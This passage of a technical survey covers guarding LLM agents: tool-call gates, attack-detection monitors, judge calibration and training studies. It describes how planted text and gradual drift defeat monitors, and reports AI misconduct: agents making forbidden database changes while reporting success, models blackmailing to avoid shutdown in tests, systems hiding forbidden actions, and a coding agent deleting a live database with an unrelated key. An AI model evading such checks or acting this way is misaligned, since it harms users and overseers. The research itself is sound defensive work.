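Leading models differ widely on this measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. The lowest rate on the firm's later results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The firm removed questions that had become too easy in October, so the September figures are not directly comparable with the later ones.

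A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. One that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is a small share of the total, but more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

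A schema can make a model guess more often by giving it no way to decline. If a field must contain a whole number, the mask sets the probability of every token that could begin "I don't know" to zero, so even a model that usually declines has to write a number unless the schema also allows an empty value.

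## Experiments with gates in front of tool calls

A tool call can also be valid but wrong, and then the mistake changes a database instead of a reply. A gate can stop such a call only if someone has encoded the right rule. Researchers have run agents with and without gates to find out how often encoded rules are right and whether they help an agent finish its work. These experiments mostly use the simulated airline and shop in τ²-bench.

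### Wrong states without error messages

The airline tasks come with a written policy and a set of tools. The cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even when the policy forbids it because of the fare or because the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The policy appears only in the model's prompt, so no program stops a forbidden cancellation.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, five times on each of the 50 tasks. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs but completed only 8% of the tasks all five times. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. The agent may then report success, and the operator has no sign that the run needs repeating.

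A language model that reads the transcript afterwards may miss these failures too. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran two other OpenAI models on the airline and shop tasks. Without gates, they changed the database when they should have left it unchanged in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of shop conversations. Two people reviewed a sample of 120 conversations and confirmed 11 such changes. A small judge model approved at least 10 of the 11, whether or not it had the policy. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol approved six without the policy. With the policy, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

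A program caught all 11 cases by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. It took the first from the benchmark's answer key, which an airline does not have for future passengers' requests.

### Four gates for an airline

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates as ordinary functions:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

A gate can read the database but not change it, and it calls no model. When it rejects a call, the agent receives the reason. The four gates block:

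- cancellations, unless the fare, booking time, insurance and flight status make the reservation eligible;
- baggage updates that charge the wrong price or remove bags against the policy;
- any change to the number of passengers;
- changes to a record that the agent has not yet read in the session.

The agents completed more tasks with the gates:

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
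|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The second set of runs makes it unlikely that the gpt-4o-mini result came from luck in the random draws. The evidence for gpt-5.2 is weaker, because nobody repeated the experiment and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. All the runs used the same 50 tasks, so the gates may do worse on new ones.

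Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked at least one call. On these, gpt-4o-mini's success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, the customer lies about the circumstances to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The cancellation gate uses facts from the database, so the lie does not affect its result.

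The experiment does not separate the effect of the block from the effect of the message that comes with it. The reason given in the message may help the agent find a better plan, and Reddy and colleagues did not test a gate that rejects calls without giving a reason. They also did not test whether repeating the four rules forcefully in the prompt would have produced some of the gain.

### Gates that are reliably wrong

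Reddy and colleagues counted each blocked call as a correct block if the benchmark's reference solution does not include that call. A gate's precision is the share of its blocks that are correct.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before change | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Like the cancellation gate, the baggage gate is deterministic, so a customer with a legitimate baggage request would be wrongly refused on every attempt until someone fixed the gate. This kind of error is easier to find and fix than a model's occasional errors.

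Precision does not measure how many forbidden calls a gate lets through. The cancellation gate's 161 correct blocks are good evidence that it rarely stops a legitimate cancellation, but the audit did not count the forbidden cancellations the gate allowed.

The audit also gives only weak support for the paper's claim that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain. When Reddy and colleagues removed that gate from the set of five, success fell by only 2 points. Success rose by 3 to 6 points when they removed any one of the others, even the passenger-count gate, whose nine blocks were all correct. These differences are small and may be due to chance.

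Replaying the reference solutions through a gate is an easy way to find false blocks before deployment. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports such a test on the airline tasks, in which a different set of rules blocked none of the 49 database changes in the reference solutions. The baggage gate would probably have failed this test.

The risk of bad rules grows when a language model writes them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model translate written policies into rules for a deterministic gate. One rule for the shop required authentication before any tool call, including calls to the two lookup tools that authenticate the customer, so no conversation could have started. When no program checked the model's rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not have worked.

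That program compares each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, so it cannot detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. In a telecom policy, the model turned "check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

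Both checks missed another mistake. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows a cabin upgrade, and the gate refused both. Yu and colleagues' hand-written scoring rules contained the same mistake, so they counted refusing an upgrade as correct.

A gate can also fail because it receives incomplete information. Im tested gates in which a model checked each proposed change, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In one shop conversation, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool's output, but the program that prepared the evidence cut each message off at character 800. Without the status, the gate rejected a legitimate change five times and then ended the conversation.

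When Reddy and colleagues' gates crash, they fail open and let the tool call through, as Claude Code's hooks do by default. This keeps bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate work, which is sensible in an experiment that measures completed tasks. An airline that considers a wrongful cancellation worse than a delay should make its gates fail closed and block the call.

### Why a block does not produce the right action

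In one airline task, gpt-4o-mini failed all five runs because it kept triggering the same rejection from the gates instead of finding a permitted plan. gpt-5.2 succeeded less often on three tasks in which the gates intervened.

In many airline tasks, however, the right action is to refuse the customer's request and change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Without gates, gpt-4o-mini scored lower than that, although Reddy and colleagues used a later, corrected set of tasks on which the do-nothing score may differ. Part of their gain may therefore come from agents making fewer wrong changes rather than solving more problems.

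The results of Yu and colleagues fit this explanation. On the airline tasks, their gate cut the share of database changes that broke an encoded rule from 66.3% to 2.6%. The number of changes fell from 353 to 116, while the success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That rise could be due to chance, but the share of tasks that the agent completed in every one of two, three or four runs rose significantly. On the retail tasks, where an agent that does nothing scores only 6% on τ-bench, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of changes. The success rate there went from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

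The position of the gate also matters. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways to require a verification step before any change to a database. One design divided the conversation into phases and restricted the agent's actions in each. Its success rate was 20.0%, compared with 46.2% for an unrestricted agent, and 4.4% of changes still came before verification, about the same share as without the phases. The other design put a single check in front of each change. None of its 467 changes came before verification, and its success rate was 49.0%.

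### Tools that enforce their own rules

Reddy and colleagues also tested gates where they expected no benefit. The shop's cancellation tool, for example, already checks whether an order is pending and returns an error if not. On eight shop tasks, gates that duplicated such checks reduced the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64. Most of this drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another benchmark whose tools generally return errors for bad calls, a simple gate never intervened in 200 test cases.

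Reddy and colleagues conclude that operators should skip redundant gates or build the policy into the tool. This is good advice for individual rules, but not for whole sets of tools. The same shop's policy requires the customer to confirm each change, but the tools do not check for this. Yu and colleagues' gate made 208 blocks in the shop, 84% of them under this confirmation rule. If the rule is read to let a single "yes" cover several announced changes, the shop's violation rate without the gate drops from 30.8% to 13.6%.

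### Multi-step rules on recorded attacks

Some attacks consist of steps that each look harmless. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether rules about sequences of actions can catch them. They wrote five rules in temporal logic, all with the same structure. The rule for deletions is

for every object a: destructive(a) → approved(a) at some earlier time

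The other four rules cover disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out and operating a device. Kekatos and colleagues applied the rules to recordings from AgentDojo and STAC, without running any agents themselves. STAC is a collection of 483 attacks, each a chain of harmless-looking calls that ends in a harmful one.

| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
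| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The share of such alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack and the other 99 were harmless, only about 2.4% of the alarms would be real. On the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but fired on 79.2% of harmless runs, because the agent's job there is to pay people. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the rules to select runs for human review, not to block actions.

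Much of this imprecision comes from the recordings. In AgentDojo the user writes one message and can't approve anything later, so none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. The rule "delete only after approval" therefore amounts to "never delete", and a list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. Four monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks. Their agreement is strong evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, but it doesn't show whether the rules are good.

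The rules also depend on a program that sorts tools into categories by words in their names. An early version treated any name containing "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval. "Slack" contains "ack", so inviting a user to the messaging service Slack counted as an approval and disabled the rules for the rest of the run. Fixing this error raised the share of AgentDojo attacks caught from 61.6% to about 70%.

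Rules that make real use of the history did better. One flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. It fired on 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for the general payment rule, and caught 70.0% of successful attacks, compared with 79.2%. But an attacker can plant text in that history. One line formatted like an account entry made the rule accept the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept only payees returned by a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked against the new rule, and the detection rate stayed the same. An attacker who can alter the data that the lookup reads could still defeat the rule.

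In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call. A live gate might have stopped those attacks at that point, or the agent might have tried another way, and the recordings cannot show which. They also cannot show how much harmless work a gate would prevent, because an agent can sometimes finish a task after a refusal. The recordings contain no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" only on logs they had written themselves.

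### Checking a decision against the physics of a machine

The airline's gates can compare a call with database records, but some fields also need to match the physical world. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built a check against physical conditions for an agent that schedules maintenance. In their main experiment, a neural network uses sensor data to estimate how many operating cycles a simulated jet engine has left. The agent receives this estimate, consults the manuals and issues a work order. An attacker may falsify the sensor data or plant instructions in a manual.

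The first check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life cannot increase, and drops by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. An engine with an estimated 80 cycles left should have about 70 left ten cycles later. An estimate of 20 or 110 at that point would conflict with the earlier one, although both numbers are within the normal range of 0 to 125. The check compares each estimate with up to 30 earlier ones that it has accepted, and calls a person if the difference exceeds a tolerance.

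Arunkumar and colleagues calculated what an attacker who knows the tolerance could achieve with a single falsified reading. With a fixed range check, the attacker could make a healthy engine seem to need immediate maintenance in 52.9% of cases, and make a failing engine seem to need none in 15.1%. The history check reduced these figures to 4.6% and zero, and sent 2.7% of normal readings to a person. They also proved that an operator can limit the average rate of such false alarms to a chosen maximum, provided that the engines in service resemble those used to set the tolerance. A limit of 5% requires the histories of at least 19 engines.

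The second check tests the agent's decision. From past errors, the system puts a margin of about 28 cycles around each estimate, so an estimate of 70 becomes a range from 42 to 98. A fixed rule turns the range into a decision:

- "maintain now" if the upper end is below 25
- "no action" if the lower end is above 60
- "inspect" otherwise

If a planted bulletin leads the agent to order immediate maintenance while correctly reporting 70 cycles, a check on the number alone would pass the order. The second check rejects it because a range from 42 to 98 requires an inspection.

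With the open model Qwen3-14B as the agent, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Protection | Planted text | Falsified sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 29% | 54% |
| History check added | 26% | 8% |
| Decision check added | 0% | 88% |
| Both checks added | 0% | 12% |

As Arunkumar and colleagues point out, the zeros follow from the design, because the second check rejects every decision that differs from the rule's. The 88% also follows from the design, because when the sensor data are false, the rule gives a wrong decision and the check makes the agent adopt it. Without the check, the model sometimes ordered an inspection instead, which happened to be safe, so checking against a corrupted record can be worse than not checking at all.

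The language model adds nothing for this one field. Five open models broke the three-line rule on 41% to 65% of normal queries, and the check corrected them every time. Ordinary code could fill in the field, as O'Neill's architecture recommends, and leave the model to interpret the manual and choose parts. ConfGuard offers almost no protection for the other fields. Planted text changed a part number, technician or date in 16% of cases with both checks and 18% with the prompt alone.

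An attacker can also defeat the history check by shifting the estimate a little at a time, because each accepted step becomes part of the history. This could cause false alarms for 63.8% of readings from healthy engines. Falsified data could also force the system to refer 96.1% of queries to a person.

Even so, the physical model lets a program check part of the decision's meaning. ConfGuard can test whether "maintain now" fits the engine's condition, while a schema can test only whether it is a permitted value. The airline has no comparable physical law from which to calculate why a passenger missed a flight.

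### What the benchmarks can show

τ²-bench mainly scores the final state of the database, so an agent can pass after breaking a rule on the way. Yu and colleagues found that 52 of 239 successful shop runs without a gate contained a violation, though most of these were second changes made on a single "yes". Answer keys can be wrong as well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which the key required the number 1628, although the correct total was $708, so an agent that did everything right failed.

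Sometimes the policy is open to dispute. *Soteria* (2026) reports a run that received full credit after GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a ticket to business class so that the customer could cancel it. The paper counts the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet in another task, the benchmark's reference solution upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes its flights. A gate has to enforce one reading of the policy on such upgrades, and the score cannot show which reading the policy's writers intended.

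How much gates help depends on the mix of tasks. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 12.4 points across all 50 airline tasks, but by 30 points on eight tasks selected because they were likely to lead to violations. On the tasks the gates affected, success rose by 19.2 points. If gates intervened in 5% of an airline's real conversations and had the same effect there, overall success would rise by about one point. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark that would show a benefit but did not find one. The closest candidate was WorkBench, a set of office tasks in which agents seldom have reason to break rules. In a trial, only one of five gates intervened.

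Newer models may propose fewer forbidden calls. The gates intervened in 83 of 250 runs with gpt-4o-mini and in 43 of 250 with gpt-5.2. None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026 as the agent, so they don't show how often a gate would intervene today or how well such a model would recover from a refusal.

Gates are harder to test on open-ended work. The airline tasks have a known final state, and a program can decide most of their rules from a few database fields. A request to improve a program or write a report has many acceptable results, and the harm may lie in the content, as it did in more than a fifth of the coding runs used to test Tether. People or learned judges must therefore decide which actions were wrong before researchers can calculate a gate's precision.

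## Measured error rates where no exact rule can be written

A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is only as reliable as the trained classifier that checks the emails. The airline can tune the classifier, rely on the model's training to make such emails rare, or do both. The undecidability theorems set no lower limit on the average error, so the error rates could be very small, but someone has to measure them.

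### Choosing a threshold

In Ray's experiments, most judges are language models that read a proposed action and return a whole number from 0 (clearly compliant) to 100 (clearly violating). An ordinary program divides the number by 100 and blocks the action if the result is at or above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions.

Suppose the airline's assistant proposes 10,000 emails, of which 200 would reveal personal data, and the airline considers two thresholds:

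| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Violations sent | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 1% | 40 | 98 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 10% | 10 | 980 |

The lower threshold stops 30 more violations but also blocks 882 more harmless emails. Only about one in six of the emails it blocks is a violation, because harmless emails are much more common than violations.

If the judge's scores are repeatable, a fixed threshold makes the gate's verdicts repeatable too, but it doesn't make them correct. If the judge always gives a harmless email a score of 0.35, a gate with a threshold of 0.3 will wrongly block that email every time.

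The Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics limits what tuning can achieve. Evidence can be scored by how many times more probable it is if the action breaks the rule than if it doesn't. A gate that blocks when this ratio exceeds a cutoff has the lowest possible false-block rate for its miss rate. Ray points out that no prompt, combination of judges or other wrapper can beat this limit without more informative evidence.

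Ray tested how much context helps a judge model identify unauthorized tool calls, using 123 pairs of calls from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. The calls in each pair were identical, but one followed an instruction from the user and the other an instruction in a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge given only the call could do no better than chance. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorized call the higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and scored the two calls equally in the other 108. A half-billion-parameter judge scored them equally in every pair.

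Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A judge that reads the written reasoning therefore has less evidence to assess. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is developing monitors that inspect the model's internal activations instead, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

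A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 5% of violations and flag 10% of harmless actions, and the gate blocks any action that either one flags. If their errors are independent, the gate misses 0.25% of violations and blocks 19% of harmless actions. If both judges miss the same violations, the miss rate stays at 5%.

### How small miss rates add up

An agent may take a hundred steps in one episode, meaning one complete run of a task. Let q be the share of steps that propose a violation, β the judge's miss rate and H the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the probability that at least one violation gets through is

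1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ

Suppose 2% of steps include a proposed violation and the judge misses 5% of those. Each step then lets a violation through with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The chance of no missed violations in 100 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of 100-step episodes contain at least one. About 63% of 1,000-step episodes do.

To reduce it to 1% over 100 steps, the airline would need a miss rate of about 0.5%. With the same judge, that would require a lower threshold, which would cause more false blocks. At a false-block rate of 10%, the gate already stops about ten harmless steps per episode.

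In practice, steps are rarely independent, because an agent that misreads its task may propose the same violation repeatedly. Dependence does not change the average number of missed violations, which is 0.1 per episode in this example, so at most 10% of episodes can contain a miss. If the misses cluster, they fall in fewer episodes, with several in each.

### Conformal calibration

An operator can choose the threshold by trial and error, but conformal calibration gives a guarantee about the resulting miss rate. Ray's procedure for a single action is:

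1. Collect n actions that are known to break the rule.
2. Have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a maximum miss rate δ and calculate k = (n + 1) × δ, rounded down to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is zero, block everything.

With 99 known violations and a maximum miss rate of 5%, k is 5. A new violation brings the total to 100 scores, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. It gets through only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%.

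This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new violations is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about how the judge works or how its scores are distributed. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but it can easily fail. If the airline calibrates on emails to passengers and the assistant then starts writing to hotels, the new violations may get lower scores than the old ones. Calibration on ordinary cases also does not carry over to an adversary, who can choose violations unlike those in the sample.

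Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average, over all violations and all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. If 4% of violations reveal medical details, a gate could miss every one of them and still meet a 5% limit on missed violations. An unlucky calibration sample can also produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of violations.

The procedure blocks everything when there are too few examples. With 17 known violations and a limit of 5%, k is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. The procedure needs at least 19 violations, the same minimum as for ConfGuard's engine histories. For an episode of 100 steps, Ray divides the 5% into 0.05% per step, which raises the minimum to 1,999. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids this division, but then whole recorded episodes must be exchangeable with whole future ones.

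A poor judge can have the same effect. On 60 labeled tool calls, with the miss rate limited to 10%, Ray's 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3% of harmless calls and the 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58%. The half-billion-parameter judge blocked all of them, even when Ray raised the limit to 30%. All three gates met the limit, so a buyer cannot tell from a certified miss rate alone how many harmless calls a gate will block.

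### A test of 23 judges

Ray's main test of calibration used 132 instructions from AgentDojo: 97 legitimate user tasks and 35 goals that attackers had planted. The 23 judges included open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, calibrated each judge on one half and measured its errors on the other.

With a limit of 5% on missed violations, all 23 judges blocked everything, because half of the 35 violations was too small a sample to confirm a miss rate that low. With a limit of 10%, the open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the planted goals but blocked 78.0% of the user tasks. With a limit of 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the uncertainty range for that estimate extended to 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that the judge had met the limit.

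Ray tried four limits for each judge, which gives 92 combinations. In 24 of them, the gate blocked everything. In 26, the miss rate was within the limit even after allowing for uncertainty. In the remaining 42, the estimated miss rate was within the limit, but its uncertainty range went above the limit.

Larger judges were not consistently better. The chance that a judge scored a random planted goal above a random user task ranged from 66% to 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. The sample was too small to rank most of the judges, and Ray estimates that detecting a 5-point difference would take about 270 to 2,000 instructions.

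The judges received only the text of each instruction, not its source. A planted goal can read like an ordinary request, so even a perfect judge could not have completely separated the two. The high false-block rates are therefore partly due to this missing information, and a gate that also receives the source of each instruction might do much better.

Rates measured on one kind of violation may not hold for another. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, caught 85% of the violations among Ray's 60 labeled tool calls and blocked 9% of the harmless ones. On the AgentDojo instructions, it caught only 54% of the planted goals and blocked 10% of the harmless items. Meta designed it to recognize harmful content, and a planted request to transfer money may not contain any.

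### When blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray also put judges in front of an agent, a 7-billion-parameter model that did AgentDojo tasks under attack, and ran 949 episodes in each setting.

| | No gate | 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 3B judge, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

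The 3B gate reduced successful attacks by more than 90%, but it did this by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The drop from 45 to 30 successful attacks with the 7B gate could be due to chance. The two gates also used different thresholds, so the table does not show that the smaller judge is better.

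Results on fixed test items did not predict how well a gate would work with a live agent. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the test of 23, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds. On banking tasks, its strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls, while successful attacks fell from 12 to 9 out of 144.

In a further run, Ray compared 389 episodes with and without a gate, all from the three groups of tasks in which attacks sometimes worked. For the 3B gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those five to the gate, because blocking one call moved the agent onto a different path where the attack succeeded. For the 7B gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, so the gate seemed to create nearly as many successful attacks as it prevented.

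Some of the attacks that appeared only with a gate may be due to ordinary variation between runs. When Ray repeated these 389 episodes under the same settings, successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38, and those with the 3B gate rose from 4 to 9. The agent and judge both ran at temperature zero, but the server did not return identical results.

Feedback matters even if those particular attacks were noise. Suppose two agents behave identically when nothing blocks them, and a judge has the same error rates on both. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. To tell them apart, the operator has to run them with the gate in place, because testing the judge on fixed examples or recording the agents without a gate would give the same results for both.

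A gate that stores its earlier verdicts can use such feedback. Ray calculated the effect for a simple model in which a blocked agent tries once more. The judge gives all second attempts the same score, but a retry is a violation 60% of the time after a high-scoring first attempt and only 2% of the time after a low-scoring one. When at most 5% of episodes were allowed to end in a violation, the best gate with a memory blocked an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode. A gate that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocked 1.14. These figures are exact for an invented agent, but real agents may respond to a block in many other ways.

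### Removing uncertain claims from an answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, also apply conformal calibration to what a model writes, removing claims from an answer until the rest is probably correct. Their system splits the answer into separate claims, has a language model score its confidence in each, and deletes those below a threshold.

The system sets its threshold using questions with known reference answers. For each question, it finds the lowest threshold at and above which every remaining claim follows from the reference answer. If the highest-scoring unsupported claim scored 0.6, that threshold is just above 0.6. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the system uses the 90th lowest of these thresholds. If the new question is exchangeable with those 99, there is at least a 90% chance that every claim left in its answer is supported.

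With GPT-4, this raised the share of fully supported answers from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test of factual accuracy, and from 78% to 93% on the question-answering benchmark NaturalQuestions. On mathematics problems, the share rose from 75% to 95%. The answers still contained most of their original claims.

An empty answer counts as correct because it claims nothing, so returning one is the equivalent here of blocking everything. An operator therefore needs to know both how much of each answer is kept and how often the kept part is correct. "Correct" means that the claims follow from a reference, such as a set of Wikipedia pages, as judged by a person or an automated checker. The reference itself may be wrong, as with any check against a record.

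Scoring each claim separately can also break a chain of reasoning. Suppose an assistant writes that a ticket cost 200, that the cancellation fee is a quarter of the fare, and that the refund is therefore 150. If the system deletes the claim about the fee, the other two are still true, but the passenger can no longer see how one leads to the other. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by considering whether the remaining claims support one another as well as whether each is true. Ray's calibration, from 2026, applies the same statistics to actions instead of claims, and deleting an action can change what the agent does next.

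### Training the model to behave better

Training can reduce q, the share of steps that propose a violation. If it cut q from 2% to 0.2% in the earlier example, and the judge still missed 5% of violations, the share of 100-step episodes with a missed violation would fall from 9.5% to 1.0%. It is hard to find out whether the improvement holds in situations unlike the training examples.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, additional training on different kinds of text and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In each dilemma, an AI system can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

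| Additional training | Misbehavior on the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% or less |

The advice conversations look much less like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They also took about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of similar dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehavior was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model.

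Training directly on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. This kind of training can make an auditor's job harder because it removes the visible sign of a problem while leaving much of the problem in place.

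Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises also helped, even though the exercises never required the tools.

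Kutasov and colleagues write that a score of 0% on these tests is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". Even if a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound applies only to situations drawn from the same source as the trials.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides broader evidence that improvements can carry over to new settings. AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also beat those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. However, all ten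 failures already had public benchmarks, and the agents could improve only what those benchmarks measured.

Earlier training affects what a model learns from the examples used in the last stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about the principles each should follow, then gave both identical training in good behavior. The models ended up with different values in situations that the shared training did not cover, and an auditor who inspected only the shared examples could not have predicted the difference.

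Lindsey was less optimistic in December 2026, reporting that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, in which the most obvious kind of training failed to carry over and only some alternatives succeeded, but it suggests that passing a few families of tests is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. None of these experiments measured how often a refund assistant invents a reason, so the airline would have to test that on its own passengers' messages.

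### Proofs about the weights

A proof about the model's weights would be stronger than any test, because it would cover every input in a stated range. Such proofs exist for neural networks much smaller than a leading language model. They usually establish a numerical property, for example that slightly changing an image's brightness cannot change the label a classifier gives it.

One method carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b and replaces any negative result with zero. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this for every unit, and if the final range is within the permitted limits, it has proved the property for all the inputs.

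The ranges a verifier computes tend to grow with each layer. For example, if an output has a range 0.6 wide and a later unit subtracts it from itself, the true result is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only ranges gets −0.6 to 0.6. More precise methods also track how the values depend on one another, but they take much more computing time. After many layers, the simple method may give a range too wide to prove anything, and the precise one may never finish.

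Language models are very large, and the properties people care about most are hard to state as limits on numbers. A verifier could try to prove that changing one word in a message never changes a classifier's score by more than 0.1. But proving that a refund assistant never misleads a passenger would require a mathematical definition of "mislead", which doesn't exist. Guaranteed safe AI faces the same obstacle. A proof about weights also applies only to the exact network examined, so any further training would require a new proof.

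## Records from deployed systems and official guidance

A proof about a gate applies only if every consequential action passes through it, and a measured error rate applies only if conditions resemble those of the test. Operators have to ensure both. In several cases from 2026 they failed to, though most of the evidence comes from the people and companies involved.

### A deleted database

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Jer Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume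 at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access key from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups.

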